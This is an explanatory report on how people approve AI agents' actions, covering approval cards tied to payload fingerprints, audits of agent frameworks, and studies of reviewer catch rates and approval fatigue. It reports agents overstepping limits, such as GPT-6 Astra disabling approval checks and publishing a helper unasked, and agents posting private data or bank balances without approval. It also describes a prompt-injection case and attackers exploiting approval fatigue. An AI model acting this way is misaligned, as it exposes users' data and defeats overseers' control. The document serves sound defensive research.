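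Asking may have prevented some mistakes, but models that ask may also be more careful in general. The simulated user never approved an unauthorized action, so the agents in that 14.0% must have asked about something else or gone ahead despite a refusal.

Limits also become harder to follow as an agent takes on more work. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the permitted scope often changed without the user saying so. Dots exceeded their scope in 8.6% of samples when five tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. Violations included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but none was severe. In a separate test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases where the change in permission was explicit. A user who lets an agent email a supplier about one order should therefore say whether that permission also covers the next order.

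An agent that asks for permission may still act before a person answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask permission for certain actions 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some cases it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. Hacking challenges are very different from office email, but an agent sending email could make the same mistake with an out-of-office reply. An enforced confirmation prevents this mistake because the tool can't run until the software receives an approval.

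Enforcement can still fail if the agent can change the approval settings. In a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the corrections. Astra gave the helper access to every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems. It also turned off approval for individual actions, then published and scheduled the helper without asking. Behavior flagged as this serious was rare, at 34 in 54,218 tasks, but in this case it left the helper free to post in a workplace chat without approval. To prevent that, developers have to keep the approval setting where the agent doesn't have permission to edit it.

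## What the approver sees and what is actually sent

Holding the send call in software ensures that nothing goes out before someone decides. But the agent may still send something different from what the person thought they were approving, because the approval card described the message badly or left part of it out, or because the message changed after approval.

### Six kinds of mismatch

The project manager's email to Daniel could go wrong in several of these ways:

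| Mismatch | What the approver expects | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | An email to Daniel at the supplier | An email to another Daniel |
| Wrong channel | A private message | A post that the whole team can read |
| Shared thread | Three separate emails | One email to three people |
| Unseen copy or attachment | One recipient and the new agenda | A blind copy to someone else, or last month's agenda |
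| Change after approval | The text on the card | A version the agent rewrote later |
| Misleading summary | "Confirms the new time" | An email that also accepts a higher price |

An approver who reads carefully can catch a wrong address if the approval card shows it, but careful reading doesn't help if the card shows only the agent's summary or if the agent changes the text after approval.

An agent can post an answer meant for one person where others can see it. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quotes a report by The Verge about a Meta engineer who was using an agent to analyze a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without getting approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and sensitive data was briefly exposed.

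Attachments are hard to check when the message contains only a link. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes developers who asked coding agents for screenshots of their software before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots and linked to them. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 such images from developers at more than 300 organisations, some showing customers' billing records. The developers saw the pictures they had asked for and had little reason to check where the agents had put them.

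An email agent that can't attach a large file could upload it somewhere public instead. The file would then already be public when the approval card appeared, so the upload needs its own confirmation.

Users sometimes approve a task without realising what the agent's messages will contain. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse, Meta's consumer agent, negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a pickup. The seller didn't realise that anyone was coming. Sood says it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or relied on authorization it already had. Even if the seller had agreed to let Muse handle the sale, he might have refused to send a message containing his address.

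### Three lawyers in one thread

In July 2026, Xiao Ma, a ChatGPT user, reported that ChatGPT had asked three lawyers for quotes in a single thread. People usually ask for competing quotes separately. In a shared thread, each lawyer can see who else is bidding, and one who replies to all reveals their price to the other two.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT asked Ma to approve the message first. An approval card with the right text and the right three addresses might not have prevented the mistake, because someone expecting three separate emails may read three names after "To:" as the people who will each get one.

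So the card would have had to show how many messages the agent was about to send and whether the recipients would see each other's addresses. "One email to three people, who will see each other's addresses" is hard to confuse with "Three separate emails". If the agent had prepared three emails, the card would also have had to let the user open each one, because the agent might have written the first lawyer's name in all of them.

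### Bank balances in a Slack channel

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected an agent to his bank account. In October 2026 he reported that it had posted his balances and a detailed list of his expenses in his company's Slack under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) identifies the agent as Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The article quotes from an exchange in which Mac told the bot it had just posted his checking account in the channel for company executives. The bot replied that it would check the channel and delete the post "if it's still up".

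*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian news summary, attributes it to a mix-up between chat names. Both could be true. The shared computer might have given an agent that could post to Slack access to the bank data, and that agent might then have chosen the wrong chat.

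Mac was shocked to find the post, so he evidently had not knowingly approved it. It's unclear from the exchange whether the bot asked him at all. He could have approved a card that showed the financial summary he wanted but not where it would be posted.

A useful card would have shown the channel's full name, the number of people in it and the account that would appear as the author. It would also have needed to show the figures, because "Post monthly financial audit" sounds like a normal message to send to a company's executives, and an approver could tell only from the text that the finances were personal.

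### Tying the approval to the payload

A card can contain all of this and still be wrong if the agent writes it. *Approve What, Exactly?*, by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill of Sports Vision AI (2026), sets two conditions for an approval to protect the user. Someone who takes control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action the software carries out.

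The second condition comes from online payments. European rules tie the code that authorises a remote payment to the amount and payee shown on the payer's screen. If either changes, the code no longer works.

The researchers built a system called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, that does the same for an agent's tool calls:

1. The agent passes its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control.
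2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form. It converts email addresses to lower case, for example, and spells out file locations in full, so that trivial differences don't matter later.
3. The gateway stores this payload and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint of the data.
4. The gateway draws the approval card from the stored payload and sends it to the user's phone. The agent never handles the card.
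5. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint, together with an approval number and a random value that the gateway uses only once.
6. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile submitted a different call under the same approval, the gateway refuses it and sends nothing.

If *p* is the payload and *C(p)* is its standard form, the fingerprint is *h* = SHA-256(*C(p)*). SHA-256 is a public formula that turns data of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single letter produces a very different result, and no one knows a practical way to find two payloads with the same fingerprint. The gateway can therefore compare two short values instead of two whole emails.

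The agent may still explain why it wants to send the message, but only in a separate box labelled as untrusted. The rest of the card follows fixed rules, and two different payloads must never produce identical cards. The card's title lists every recipient, including copied ones, and the gateway checks whether the user has written to each of them before. The card also shows invisible characters and displays a warning beside very long values.

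Each approval expires and works only once, so if the connection drops, the agent can't use it to send the same email twice. ASU also lets the user tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission. The permission covers only calls that match the approved one in every field, except fields the user has explicitly left open within a limit. The project manager could let the agent send Daniel five more updates this week with different text, but the agent would still need her approval to change the recipient.

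The researchers compared cards by showing them to 15 language models instead of human approvers. In one example, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent also blind-copied an outsider and didn't mention it in its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

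Across all the tests, the gateway's card raised the models' catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often a person would notice the extra recipient.

Most of this benefit doesn't require a phone. In these experiments, showing the card on a second device had no measurable advantage over having trusted software show it on the user's own computer. A company that wants to fix misleading summaries could therefore start by changing where the card gets its text.

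### A recipient list that changes after approval

Suppose the project manager's agent proposes an email to Daniel. While the approval card is waiting, someone at the supplier replies to the thread and copies in the sales team. The project manager then approves the email, but the agent rebuilds its tool call from the updated thread and replies to everyone.

| Field | Approved payload | Payload at sending time |
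|---|---|---|
| From | Her work account | Her work account |
| To | daniel@supplier.example | daniel@supplier.example, sales@supplier.example |
| Text | "The meeting has moved to Thursday at three." | "The meeting has moved to Thursday at three." |
| Attachment | agenda.pdf | agenda.pdf |
| Fingerprint | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |

The recipient list is part of the payload, so *h*₂ differs from *h*₁ and the gateway blocks the new version, even though the text is identical and replying to everyone might be sensible. The agent can still send the stored email to Daniel alone. To include the sales team, it has to ask again, and the new card should highlight the added address so she doesn't have to compare the two versions.

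If she had approved only the use of the send_email tool, or only the text, her approval would still have covered the email after the recipient changed. The same thing happens if the software stores a simple "yes" for the conversation and then runs whatever call the agent submits next.

The fingerprint detects changes only to the data it is computed from. If the payload includes the file name agenda.pdf but not the file's contents, the agent could replace the file without changing the fingerprint. The gateway should copy the attachment at the time of approval or include a fingerprint of its contents in the payload.

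Who receives a message and what they read can change after approval, even if the payload doesn't. The address sales@supplier.example may be a mailing list that gains a member before delivery. A link may lead to a shared document that the agent keeps editing. The approval card could at least show who can open the document, or the agent could send a fixed copy instead of a link.

Exact matching also blocks some harmless changes. If the agent corrects a typing error after approval, the fingerprint changes and the user has to approve the email again. Software could let small edits through, but it would need to recognise which ones leave the meaning unchanged, since changing only two letters can turn "Thursday" into "Tuesday".

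### How current frameworks handle approvals

Developers usually build the approval step with a framework, a package of ready-made code for running agents. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks to find out what their approval steps guarantee. They ran tests on nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

They could measure whether an approved call stayed the same in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed:

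| Approval mechanism | Result | What happens between approval and action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed task if the call's inputs differ |
| AutoGen (code approval) | Pass | Runs exactly the approved code |
| Model Context Protocol (Python SDK) | Pass | Keeps the inputs on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Rejects mismatched approvals, but trusts its saved session |
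| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever inputs are in the saved task |
| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever inputs are in the saved task |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Takes the inputs from a message history that the application supplies |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | Fail, low severity | Lets later code change inputs that an earlier check approved |

In the mechanisms that failed, an email could change after the user approved it without triggering a new approval request. The audit looked for ways this could happen and did not count how often it happened in real use.

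A pass doesn't guarantee an accurate approval card either. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through a form. The researchers used it to request approval for two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. The server wrote the same text for both requests, and both payments went ahead after the user accepted. The protocol's guidance is to use a different mode for sensitive requests.

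Every framework that gives the developer structured inputs also leaves the developer to build the approval card, so an application can show all of the inputs, a few of them or only the model's summary. Of the ten frameworks, only OpenClaw included a card that exposes invisible characters and limits text length. No framework produces a signed record that an outsider could use to check what a user approved, so an employee who disputes having approved an email would have only the company's own log as evidence.

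The researchers separately examined Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which ties each approval to a fingerprint of the whole action and blocked calls that changed after approval. They considered it the strongest outside design they tested. ASU resisted most of the twelve kinds of attack they tried on the approval step.

These results apply to the frameworks' built-in approval steps, and a careful developer can add the missing protections. The researchers did not test finished commercial products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

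### Whether better cards lead to better decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens on people. Its main example is an email that would pass any fingerprint check. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

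The recipient is correct, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name looks normal. The card could show the exact payload, and the agent could send it unchanged. To recognise the problem, the approver has to know what went into the file several steps earlier and remember the original restriction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

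- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the proposed action.
- The second interface added the exact inputs of the tool call.
- The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete log of what the agent had done, in order of time.
- The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third. It quoted the user's instruction at the top and put one sentence about the combined effect just above the buttons.

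In the invoice example, that sentence said the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the user's rule. Participants could open the events behind the sentence and check for themselves.

Each participant made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

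| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Catch rate | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 45.0% | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 56.7% | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, instruction and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 67.5% | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 75.8% | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

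With a short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact inputs lowered this to 43%. The rate stayed that high partly because, in two thirds of the unsafe requests, the violation depended on earlier events, so people could not see it from the inputs alone. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of how often people overlook a wrong address shown on the card.

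The extra information took longer to review. At the median speeds, the consultant who gets 40 requests a week would spend about 11 minutes a week on short descriptions and 22 minutes on the fourth interface. Participants also rated both detailed interfaces considerably more demanding than the short description.

The last two interfaces showed the same facts, so comparing them is the most informative about layout. Participants approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen stated the combined effect, and they understood the requests somewhat better. After statistical adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% credible interval, the range that most plausibly contains the true difference, ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the new layout may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. The evidence that it saved time was a little stronger.

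The study had other limits. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. Volunteers judging invented requests have less at stake than people whose own names are on the emails. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious, and a person whose agent is nearly always right may pay far less attention.

The participants also saw only correct statements of the combined effect, which software in a real product would have to work out. The researchers' version does this by tracking where each file came from. When the agent creates a file, the software gives it the combined history of everything the agent used to make it. So report.csv inherits "raw invoice rows" from its source, even if the agent renames it or converts it to another format. The method is deliberately cautious, so a file can inherit history from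 a document that contributed nothing to it.

In a separate test, this software detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked enough evidence for the other six. When the software misses a violation, the card might falsely reassure the approver, and an approver who had learned to rely on such statements might be worse off than one who had to read the log. The researchers recommend testing this by showing people wrong statements on purpose, a form of planted error.

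### When the card is right and the decision is wrong

Even with a complete and accurate card, the approver must still judge what the message will do. In a third of the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the problem was evident from the proposed call itself, such as a recipient the user had ruled out. Participants still approved 10 of 40 such requests with the log and 7 of 40 with the fourth interface. They may have overlooked the relevant line or read it without seeing why it was a problem.

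Software can warn the approver about effects that it can work out from the payload and from records it can look up. For example, it can warn that three lawyers will see each other's names, that a channel includes people outside the company, or that the user has never written to an address before.

Other effects depend on the people involved. If the project manager's email apologises for "our mistake" in the delivery schedule, the supplier may treat it as an admission of liability. Even if the card shows the full sentence and the agent sends exactly what she approved, the project manager still has to recognise the legal risk herself or ask someone who would.

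## What edit and rejection rates show about review

Edit and rejection rates are the easiest evidence to collect about whether people review what an AI writes, because companies already keep the logs. But when a draft is sent unchanged, the log doesn't show whether the approver noticed a problem. If a drafted email says "our mistake", an approver who overlooks the legal risk leaves the same record as one who notices it and decides to send the email anyway.

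The best data come from hospitals, where software drafts replies to patients' questions and clinicians review them before sending. The recipient is fixed in this form of draft-then-approve. The data show how well people check text, but not whether they would notice a wrong address or attachment.

### Two reviewers with the same unchanged-send rate

Three quantities determine the unchanged-send rate, *U*:

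- *e* is the share of drafts that are bad, meaning they contain an error that matters.
- *s* is the share of good drafts that the reviewer changes anyway, usually for style.
- *c* is the catch rate.

A draft goes out unchanged if it is good and the reviewer leaves it alone, or if it is bad and the reviewer misses the error:

*U* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

Of the 40 client emails the consultant reviewed, 4 were bad drafts, and she caught half of them. She also edited or rejected 8 of the 36 good ones. The formula gives 0.9 × 28/36 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the 30 of 40 emails she sent as drafted.

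Now take two reviewers who each get 100 drafts:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 5 | 20 |
| Bad drafts caught | 5 (*c* = 100%) | 0 (*c* = 0%) |
| Good drafts edited for style | 15 of 95 (*s* = 16%) | 20 of 80 (*s* = 25%) |
| Good drafts sent unchanged | 80 | 60 |
| Bad drafts sent unchanged | 0 | 20 |
| Unchanged-send rate | 80% | 80% |

A manager reading the logs sees 80 untouched drafts and 20 edited ones in both cases. Reviewer B looks diligent, since editing 20 drafts takes some effort. An unchanged-send rate of 80% gives one equation with three unknowns, so the number of bad messages sent could be anywhere from 0 to 80.

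*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) notes that few edits to a hospital AI's drafts can mean either that the drafts are accurate or that reviewers are careless. Approval rates in coding agents such as Claude Code are ambiguous for the same reason.

### How clinicians use drafts

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In live hospital pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

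*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases. Their use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians had many unneeded drafts on their screens.

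Clinicians' replies that started from an AI draft had a median response time of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The time clinicians spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) measured reading and writing separately for 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. Each clinician saw the patient's message and a draft, then chose to start from the draft or a blank page. The software did not let them send the draft immediately.

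Clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58%), but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording. Use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics, even though the model had the same instructions for every specialty.

| Median time | Blank reply | Draft, at least a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, before starting the reply | 34 s | 53 s |
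| Writing | 88 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s |

With drafts, clinicians spent less time writing and more time reading, with no significant time saved overall. A typical draft had about 50 words, which takes roughly 13 seconds to read, so the extra 19 seconds of reading is consistent with clinicians checking the text. But the extra time may also reflect clinicians choosing drafts for messages that needed more thought.

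Earlier results were similar. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that drafts increased reading time without significantly changing reply time in a 2024 UC San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. In one of that study's examples, the draft about knee and elbow pain had 103 words and the physician's reply had 59.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says physicians may spend longer editing AI-written replies than writing their own. But the researchers compared the text of AI-written replies with real ones, which is weaker evidence about time than a log of how long people took.

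Clinicians who ignore four drafts in five clearly don't accept whatever the software offers, but these studies don't report how many errors remained in the drafts they used. Clinicians probably chose the better drafts, so errors may have been rarer in those and easier to overlook.

### When most drafts go out unchanged

An experiment at an Indian eye hospital came much closer to the 80% in the example. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

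| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts left unchanged | – | 110 of 144 (76%) | 93 of 144 (65%) |
| Average time, all answers | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time, edited answers only | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The AI-assisted answers were more accurate and complete than those doctors wrote alone, and fewer were harmful. So doctors often sent drafts unchanged partly because the drafts were good. Almost all the time saved came from drafts the doctors didn't edit. When they edited a draft, they took about as long as when they wrote from scratch.

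The unchanged-send rate also depended on the interface. For the same questions, it was 76% with direct editing and 65% with instructions. Three doctors used their phones for one session and found it awkward to place the cursor or delete long passages. Someone approving an agent's email on a phone might leave a clumsy or slightly wrong sentence unchanged for the same reason.

Some doctors noticed a problem in a draft and left it in. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week, and a doctor who normally says two weeks kept it because it was "not completely wrong". Whether this counts as a missed error depends on who decides which drafts are bad. The person whose name is on an agent's email may have a stricter standard than the company that measures the catch rate.

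### Four planted errors in 18 drafts

In 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and their colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Baltimore–Washington area, published a simulation that used planted errors in draft replies to patients to measure directly how often reviewers catch mistakes. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites and showed each one 18 patient messages with AI drafts. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient.

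Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- The name of a medication had a typing error.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- The reply attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

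Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors and only one caught all four. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Most missed even the typing error, which needed only close reading to catch. Five noticed the possible ketoacidosis.

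Of the 20 physicians, 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians edited each draft without correcting the error.

The formula for *U* ignores this possibility, because it assumes that a bad draft the reviewer misses goes out unchanged. To correct it, let *t* be the share of missed bad drafts that the reviewer edits for some other reason:

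*U* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) + *e*(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)

If physicians missed 67% of the bad drafts and sent about 40% of them untouched, *t* is roughly 0.4. So an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. A manager who left edited emails out of an audit, assuming someone had read them properly, would overlook many errors.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measured catch rate. In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

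Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations. People tend to monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and most of the 18 drafts were fine. A plausible diagnosis in the draft can also stop a physician from considering a less likely one. They suggest that software highlight critical details such as medication names, so that physicians know what to verify. That could have helped with the typing error, but software can't highlight a warning that isn't in the draft.

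The simulation was small and limited to one hospital system. The patients were invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of them, and a careless reply would harm no one. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many of the same warning signs they would have missed without them. More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. If an agent makes mistakes much less often, the person approving its emails may be less alert than these physicians were.

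Reviewers can do much better on other tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A transcript is easier to check because reviewers can compare it with the original conversation. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, as they were for the physicians who overlooked the ketoacidosis.

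### Time spent on each draft

Timing reviews can help catch the worst ones. Someone who approves a 200-word email two seconds after opening it hasn't read it. The eye doctors spent an average of about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, a figure calculated from the times for all answers and for edited ones. The drafts were about 60 words long, so on average the doctors had time to read each one once.

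A long review time is harder to interpret. The Dutch researchers excluded messages with reading times over ten minutes, because the clinician had probably been interrupted or was doing something else. Similarly, an approval card that stays open for an hour may only mean that the approver was away.

Careful review can also produce very few edits. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic diseases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but reported no meaningful time savings, because they were responsible for the result and still had to verify everything. They resemble Reviewer A, although the study relied on their own ratings of time and effort. A company that saw few edits and a large drop in review time would have more reason to worry about careless review.

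### What people edit

The content of the edits is more informative than their number. Five of Reviewer A's 20 edits correct an error, while all of Reviewer B's are about style.

Sharma and colleagues classified the eye doctors' changes as 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 changes of wording. Only about a fifth were corrections, so the edit rate mostly measured how much the doctors wanted to shorten and adapt the drafts. If the model had written shorter answers, the doctors would have sent more drafts unchanged, without any change in the drafts' accuracy or the doctors' attention.

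Some of the most important edits were tiny. The model answered no when asked whether doctors put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and one doctor changed the answer to yes. Software that measures the similarity between the draft and the final text would barely register that edit.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes earlier research on clinical notes for typically giving each note an overall similarity score without showing what had changed. The Dutch study's figure for "words adjusted" has a related weakness. It compares only the word counts of the draft and the reply, so replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" would count as no adjustment.

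Software could report changes to names, dates, prices and recipients in an agent's emails separately from changes to wording, because these edits are the most likely to be corrections. It would still miss many other corrections, such as a deleted apology.

When the reviewer asks the model to make a change, someone has to check that it made the right one. In five cases, the model didn't follow the eye doctors' instructions exactly. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, and it deleted the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

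### Planted errors and later audits

A company can repeat the MedStar test in ordinary work by occasionally inserting a wrong price or date into a proposed email. It then records whether the reviewer catches the error, as Reviewer A would and Reviewer B would not. If the reviewer approves the email, the software holds it back so the client never sees the mistake.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reach recipients. Suppose reviewers correct 2 real errors per 100 drafts and catch one third of the planted ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, about 6 drafts in 100 contained an error, and 4 of those were sent uncorrected. This estimate would be too low if the planted errors were mostly obvious typos and the real ones were omitted warnings.

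Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. Someone who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%, using a 95% confidence interval. For someone who catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Most companies would have to combine results from many employees, which could hide one who approves everything.

In an audit, a second person rereads messages that have already been sent. They should find about five bad emails in a sample of 20 that Reviewer B sent unchanged, and none among Reviewer A's. The audit comes too late for the recipients, but it uses real errors rather than invented ones.

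The auditor also needs to establish who was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted data on the quality of hospital care. In nearly half of their disagreements, the human had made the mistake. A reviewer can therefore make a good draft worse, and an auditor who treats every logged edit as a correction would count that as a success. Some errors appear only later, so Alibaba's test on Taobao tracked how often customers returned with the same problem.

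### When approval counts as human control

Banks face this problem when they must show that a person really controls an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for financial institutions to describe and test their agents, with five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

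A bank can't claim T2 just because its software requires approval. If the logs show that employees consistently click "approve" without reading, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings, and the bank has to describe it as more autonomous than intended.

As evidence for T2, Hsu and colleagues ask how long people take to approve, how often they edit and reject, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect and its consequences. They also ask for samples of review quality and tests with harmless but materially incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect.

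The log figures alone could misclassify both reviewers. Reviewer B edits a fifth of the drafts and might spend a normal amount of time on them, so B would appear to be reviewing them properly. If Reviewer A's agent improved until it made almost no mistakes and matched her style, she would edit and reject almost nothing, and would appear to be approving drafts without reading them. Employees who knew that the bank counted edits could also change a greeting now and then to appear careful. It is much harder to fake careful review when the bank uses planted proposals and sampled reviews.

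The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet validated thresholds for these measures. Hsu and colleagues do not settle which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review, or whether catching planted errors predicts how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labor protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish employees.

Punishment could also distort the results. An employee who fears discipline for missing a planted error has a reason to reject anything unusual. She would catch more errors and reject more good emails to clients, so a fair test has to count both.

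## How repeated approval requests weaken attention

Even a careful employee can miss a planted error, such as a wrong price, after approving 60 harmless requests in one morning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose. For example, an attacker could make an agent ask about dozens of harmless emails before the one that forwards a contract.

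### Habituation, automation bias and rare errors

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. In a field experiment published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller in a group whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

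Browser warnings are the best-known example, but people don't ignore all of them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of warnings about a website's security certificate without reading them. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found lower rates in a field study, published in 2013, of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's, and past no more than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. So the response depends heavily on the warning's design and subject.

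Something similar may happen when people review an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments, so the results could reflect habituation, justified trust or both.

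Automation bias works differently, because it can affect someone's first decision. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The aid failed to point out certain events that were visible on the instruments. Students with the aid missed about two in five of these events, while students without it missed almost none.

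Coding agents have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling confident that the code was right. A wrong price in a well-written email is also a silent failure.

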